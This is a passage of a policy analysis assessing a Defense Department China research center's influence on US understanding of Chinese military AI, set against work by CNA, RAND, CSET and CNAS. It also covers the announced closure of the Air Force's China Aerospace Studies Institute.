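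If the Pentagon uses the center's data, it is unlikely to do so on AI. The center's most reusable figures are probably those in its 2017 study of Chinese military diplomacy from 2003 to 2016, a subject the Pentagon also reports on. The center has published no comparable count of AI contracts, patents or weapons.

### Contacts that leave no record

Some of the center's influence would not appear in footnotes, because it belongs to the defense department and its researchers can talk privately to the officials who write the annual report. Some people have also worked both at the center and elsewhere in the department. David Helvey, a Pentagon official who worked on Asia policy, spent time at the center. Isaac Kardon, who testified on Chinese overseas bases at the 2019 hearing, had been a research analyst there for two years before he joined the Naval War College.

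The center can more easily get a study read when a former colleague works in the relevant office, and an official who has worked at the center knows whom to call there. Such people carry knowledge both to and from the center, but most of what Helvey or Kardon could have taken from it concerned other subjects, because the center had written so little about AI. A career history would count as evidence on AI only if the person had worked on AI at the center or later drafted the Pentagon's passages on it.

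Wuthnow made the best case for unrecorded influence in 2020. He told the Commission that scholars outside the intelligence agencies "do a lot of the foundational research on the PLA", and added in his written statement that constraints on the agencies had historically left much of this work to outsiders. If he was right, an intelligence analyst who writes about Chinese command software may be relying on years of open research into how PLA headquarters work, some of it from the center, without thinking to cite it. The claim is plausible, though he was asking for money for his own profession.

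Commissioner Larry Wortzel disagreed with part of it. He said that the agencies now had superb Chinese speakers and that translation services let anyone else read almost any article. He also said that China had cut off foreigners' access to many publications, and that the intelligence agencies were obtaining such material secretly and classifying it, so researchers without a clearance could not read it. Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2020, which strengthens his first point and makes the center's language skills less scarce. His second point means that the Pentagon's report may draw on PLA documents on AI that the center's researchers have never seen in their unclassified work. If so, the Pentagon has less reason to depend on the center for the report than the center's place inside the defense department would suggest.

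## The center beside CNA, RAND, CSET and CNAS

Officials can also learn about Chinese military AI from at least four other American institutes: CNA, RAND, CSET and CNAS. Each has published more on the subject than the center. The center can hardly have changed its readers' views on points these institutes had already covered.

Like the center, CNA and RAND depend on Pentagon money. Both are nonprofits, but they run research centers that the government funds and relies on for long-term advice. They may have written studies of Chinese AI that the Defense Department never released. CSET, part of Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with a large philanthropic grant, so it can choose a subject and publish its findings without a military client.

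| Institute | Main funding | Chinese material used on AI | Main public work on Chinese military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center | Defense Department, through NDU | Technical papers on image recognition | One article by an intern, 2021 |
| CNA | Defense contracts, mainly from the Navy | Articles by military writers | Survey of PLA thinking, 2021 |
| RAND | Mostly government contracts | Journals, newspapers, officers' statements | Study of AI integration, 2026 |
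| CSET | Philanthropic grants | Journals and purchasing records | Several studies since 2020 |
| CNAS | Foundations, companies and governments | Strategists' writings, speeches, official documents | Report in 2017, testimony in 2019 and 2024 |

### From military journals to purchasing records

The early studies relied on what Chinese officers and engineers wrote. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, which CNAS published in 2017, took its title from a Chinese idea that combat will one day move too fast for humans to follow, so armies will have to leave more decisions to machines. Kania argued that the PLA hoped to use AI to overtake the US military as well as to catch up with it. Wuthnow relied on the report when he discussed intelligentization in his 2020 testimony.

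In 2020 CSET reviewed Chinese journal articles on military uses of AI, and in 2021 CNA surveyed 52 Chinese articles on the subject. Surveys like these are more informative than a single alarming quote from a colonel because they show which ideas recur, but they leave open whether anyone who controls funding in the PLA agreed.

Purchasing records are better evidence of the PLA's intent than essays are, because a contract commits money. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers searched more than 66,000 PLA records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about half of one percent. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is rough because secret purchases don't appear in public records.

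In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET went back to the journals to study the problems Chinese experts saw with military AI. His *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reported their worries about military data, sensors, networks and testing. Barker had found the shortage of data three years earlier in a much narrower set of papers, but Bresnick's study gave officials a fuller list of the obstacles.

RAND's latest study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, also uses Chinese publications. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. They concluded that the PLA intends to use AI to strengthen its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Chinese writers wanted to build AI into each part of the chain, combine information from domains such as sea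 and space, get several AI agents to work together, and improve data transmission. Official PLA media also wrote often about AI in logistics.

Wang and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognize how hard this integration would be, and that it might create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. If ships, aircraft and missile units all depend on one network for their targets, for example, an enemy that disrupts the network can weaken all of them. The PLA plans to attack US networks for the same reason.

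Bresnick's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, draws on CSET's examination of thousands of public PLA procurement requests from the previous three years. The PLA asked for AI to pilot unmanned vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. It also wanted software to help commanders make decisions and tools to produce fake images and video. Many requests set short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is running quick, fairly cheap experiments with technology it can get now instead of waiting for breakthroughs.

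*China's AI Arsenal* concludes that the PLA "is delivering", but a procurement request can't establish that. A request shows that an office wanted something and could describe it, but not that a supplier built it, that it worked, or that a combat unit received it. *China's AI Arsenal* partly acknowledges this problem, warning that developing autonomous drones is different from using them well on a contested battlefield.

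### Ambition and obstacles

American researchers broadly agree that the PLA badly wants AI and has serious problems adopting it. They differ over whether that desire or those problems will matter more in the next few years.

CSET has published strong evidence for both views, some of it by the same author, Bresnick, who emphasized obstacles in 2024 and the speed of Chinese experimentation in 2026. The PLA may have made progress in between, but his sources also changed, from journal articles, in which engineers describe problems they haven't solved, to purchase requests, in which offices describe what they hope to get. The articles would therefore be more pessimistic than the requests even if nothing in the PLA had changed.

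CNAS moved the other way, from Kania's emphasis on ambition in 2017 to Stokes's more cautious testimony in 2024. CNA's survey is mainly evidence of ambition, because it examined what Chinese theorists hoped AI would do. RAND's 2026 study falls between these views. The center's researchers have mostly stressed obstacles. Saunders described trouble recruiting technical staff, and Wuthnow doubted that commanders were learning to use the new technology. Barker also saw serious technical limits, though he expected the PLA to push ahead.

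The case for taking Chinese ambition more seriously rests on the pace of the PLA's experiments. The PLA can try many inexpensive ideas and abandon most of them. *China's AI Arsenal* argues that it will learn even from systems that fail, and that subsidies and tax incentives encourage civilian technology companies to adapt their products for military use.

A unit that flies hundreds of trial drones can learn to stop them from destroying one another, but those flights won't teach it what signals US radars would transmit in a war. The same article lists radar signatures and classified images of military equipment among the data that AI needs, and notes that the PLA lacks many of these datasets and has little combat experience. More prototypes won't provide that experience, although realistic exercises and simulation could help.

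In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Nouwens (2025) wrote that the lack of systematic and reliable information makes it impossible to quantify how far AI has entered Chinese forces. She proposed using progress in China's civilian decision-making software as a rough indicator of military progress. This could give early warning, but it would probably overstate what the PLA can do, because a civilian user such as a delivery company has plentiful data and no enemy trying to deceive it. Repeat purchases, deliveries to ordinary units and use in large exercises would be better indicators.

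### Party control and AI in command

The center's usual subjects are most relevant to who will use the software. Officers still have to recognize when a program recommends a bad plan. The services also have to share their data before a system can combine it, which depends on the joint command structure that the center has studied for years.

Its work on party control has also become more relevant, because several writers now think that Chinese leaders may want AI as a substitute for officers they don't trust. Nouwens suggested that if corruption continues in the senior ranks, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal commanders. She described such a "command brain" as a distant goal, hindered by political risk, unreliable data and a lack of talent. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that the PLA may use AI to make up for a "weak, inexperienced officer corps" and misread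 an opponent's signals as a result.

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) based the argument on the purges. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The commission has now lost five of the six members Xi appointed in 2022, leaving only Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim sees both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's distrust of his army's competence.

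Yet the army's own newspaper insists that AI will not replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. The number of articles stating outright that a human commander must have the last word when the army uses AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

Much of that increase reflects the paper's growing interest in AI. Its AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, while statements of human authority rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per 100 AI articles. The PLA has kept the principle as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, but most of its AI coverage doesn't mention it. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the institution's commitments, not of officers' private beliefs.

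The leadership's insistence on political control could also slow the adoption of AI, as Stokes expected for strategic decisions, but the effect would depend on the software. The leadership could eagerly buy a tool that shows Beijing what a distant commander sees and checks the commander's plans against its own, because that would strengthen central control. It could also restrict weapons that choose targets after losing contact with headquarters, since they would weaken that control.

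The center is well placed to test this idea. Its researchers could examine which headquarters receives a decision tool's output, whether political officers can see it, and who may overrule it. Counts of articles and purchasing requests leave out this information, and the center has not published a study of it.

### Citations of the center

The clearest citation of the center in this literature is CSET's reference to Wuthnow on the value of open sources for studying the PLA. It shows that a center researcher helped justify a method, but not that CSET took any conclusion about Chinese AI from the center.

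Other work cites other sources even on subjects the center knows well. Lim links to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis of the emptying of the Central Military Commission. *China's AI Arsenal* discusses the weakness of Chinese officers without naming the center, though magazine articles seldom credit every source. Nouwens shares the center's interest in corruption and loyalty, but the purges have been in the news for years, and any analyst of PLA command would have to consider them.

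AI specialists may still have learned about PLA command from the center's books, or heard its researchers' views at the joint conferences with RAND, without citing either.

### Morris's criticism of Chinese military studies

Some of the center's methods are open to a criticism that Morris (2026) made of the whole field in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*. Morris, who has taken part in dozens of wargames at RAND and elsewhere, argued that analysts increasingly infer Chinese strategy from outdated doctrinal texts. The PLA has reorganized since many of these texts were published, and its newer newspaper and journal articles are vague about wartime use or full of political jargon. As a result, it is largely unknown how AI and autonomous systems fit into Chinese campaign plans. Less capable analysts may fill the gap by assuming that the PLA would act like US forces.

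China has made the problem worse with rules, issued by its internet regulator in February 2025, that restrict who may publish military information online and what they may publish. According to Morris, the banned material includes weapons tests, exercises, and the undisclosed structures and tasks of military units. He places much of the blame on the PLA and wants the US government to make its translations of foreign military texts public again, perhaps through the Library of Congress.

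The criticism clearly applies to Wuthnow's 2020 testimony on AI, in which he used a 2013 textbook to judge what the PLA was teaching. It also applies to any center study that relies on old manuals to predict how Chinese commanders would fight. The rules on unit structures particularly threaten the center's work because organization is one of its main subjects.

There are good replies to parts of this criticism. The center draws on more than doctrine. It has counted China's military exchanges, tracked promotions and purges, and talked to staff at the Academy of Military Science. Saunders and Wuthnow were also asking Congress for more open-source research years before Morris's article.

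New manuals would not resolve most questions about AI either. Doctrine shows how the PLA means to fight, but CSET's purchasing records are better evidence of what it is trying to acquire, and Barker's technical papers were better evidence of what its researchers could build in 2021. The center could combine such records with its knowledge of PLA organization, for instance by identifying which commands order AI tools and whether those tools are compatible. Its main weakness on AI is that it has done so little of this work, and better access to doctrine would not fix that. Morris linked to RAND's 2026 study as his source on how the PLA studies new military technologies.

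### The Air Force's China institute

The supply of translated doctrine may soon shrink further. In September 2026 the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute announced that Air University, where it is based, had decided to close it. The institute has translated major PLA texts into English, including the 2013 and 2020 editions of *Science of Military Strategy*. Stokes also cited it in his 2024 testimony on military AI.

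According to *经费停拨，美军对华智库CASI将正式关闭* (山猫, 2026), an article about the notice on the Chinese news site Guancha, all of the institute's posts lost their funding on 1 October. The institute said it would try to meet its commitments until March 2027, after which its researchers would have to find other work. It cancelled a tenth-anniversary event planned for February.

The Air Force disputes that this amounts to closure and says the institute's mission will continue, but the institute's director says the change will effectively end it (Scanlon 2026, *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute*). Federal News Network's *Air Force to dismantle its premiere China Aerospace Studies Institute* (2026) describes the institute as closing.

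The institute's director, Brendan Mulvaney, said that civilians had always done all the research. He said uniformed staff might keep the name and the website going, but could not maintain the same research program without new people. The staffing figures support him. Mattis and Nye (2026), in *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?*, reported that the institute had ten civilian staff. On the military side, it had two master sergeants and a deputy's position that had been empty for more than a year.

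In 2025 the institute's website had nearly 80,000 visitors and more than 50,000 report downloads, and military units booked its traveling course on the PLA. These figures show the institute's reach but don't measure its influence, and no comparable figures are public for the center. According to Mulvaney, the decision had nothing to do with the institute's mission. Air University mainly teaches, and the institute has no students of its own.

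Mattis and Nye argue that outside organizations can't replace it because they don't translate doctrine on the same scale or teach units across the force. Both are affiliated with the Jamestown Foundation, which publishes research on the PLA, including Barker's article, so they know the work well. They are arguing that institutions like their own couldn't fill the gap.

The leaders of the House Select Committee on China responded on 4 November. The committee's *Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes* (2026) announced that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, had asked the Air Force for a briefing. In their letter to Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, they warned that losing in-house expertise could force agencies to rely on costly outside contractors. The request shows support in both parties but does not restore funding for salaries.

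If contractors take over, CNA and RAND are obvious candidates, and both already publish more on Chinese military AI than the center does. The center could not easily take on the work, because its four named researchers would be replacing ten specialists in air, space and missile forces. The center and the institute have been physically close. According to Air University, the institute hosted four Air Force Academy cadets at a facility at NDU in the summer of 2023.

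The center has firmer legal protection than the Air Force's institute because Congress required the Secretary of Defense to establish it, whereas the Air Force set up its own institute and could withdraw the money. Mattis and Nye report that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps centers on China remain intact, so the Air Force's decision is not evidence of a plan to close them all. But a law that requires a center with a director doesn't guarantee that the center will have enough researchers to cover AI.

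Hegseth's November orders could also affect staffing. They create "Warfighter Chair" positions at the senior colleges for commanders who have recently returned from operations, Newsroom America reported. Those officers could tell students how US units use AI in the field, but few are likely to read Chinese well enough to study how the PLA uses it.
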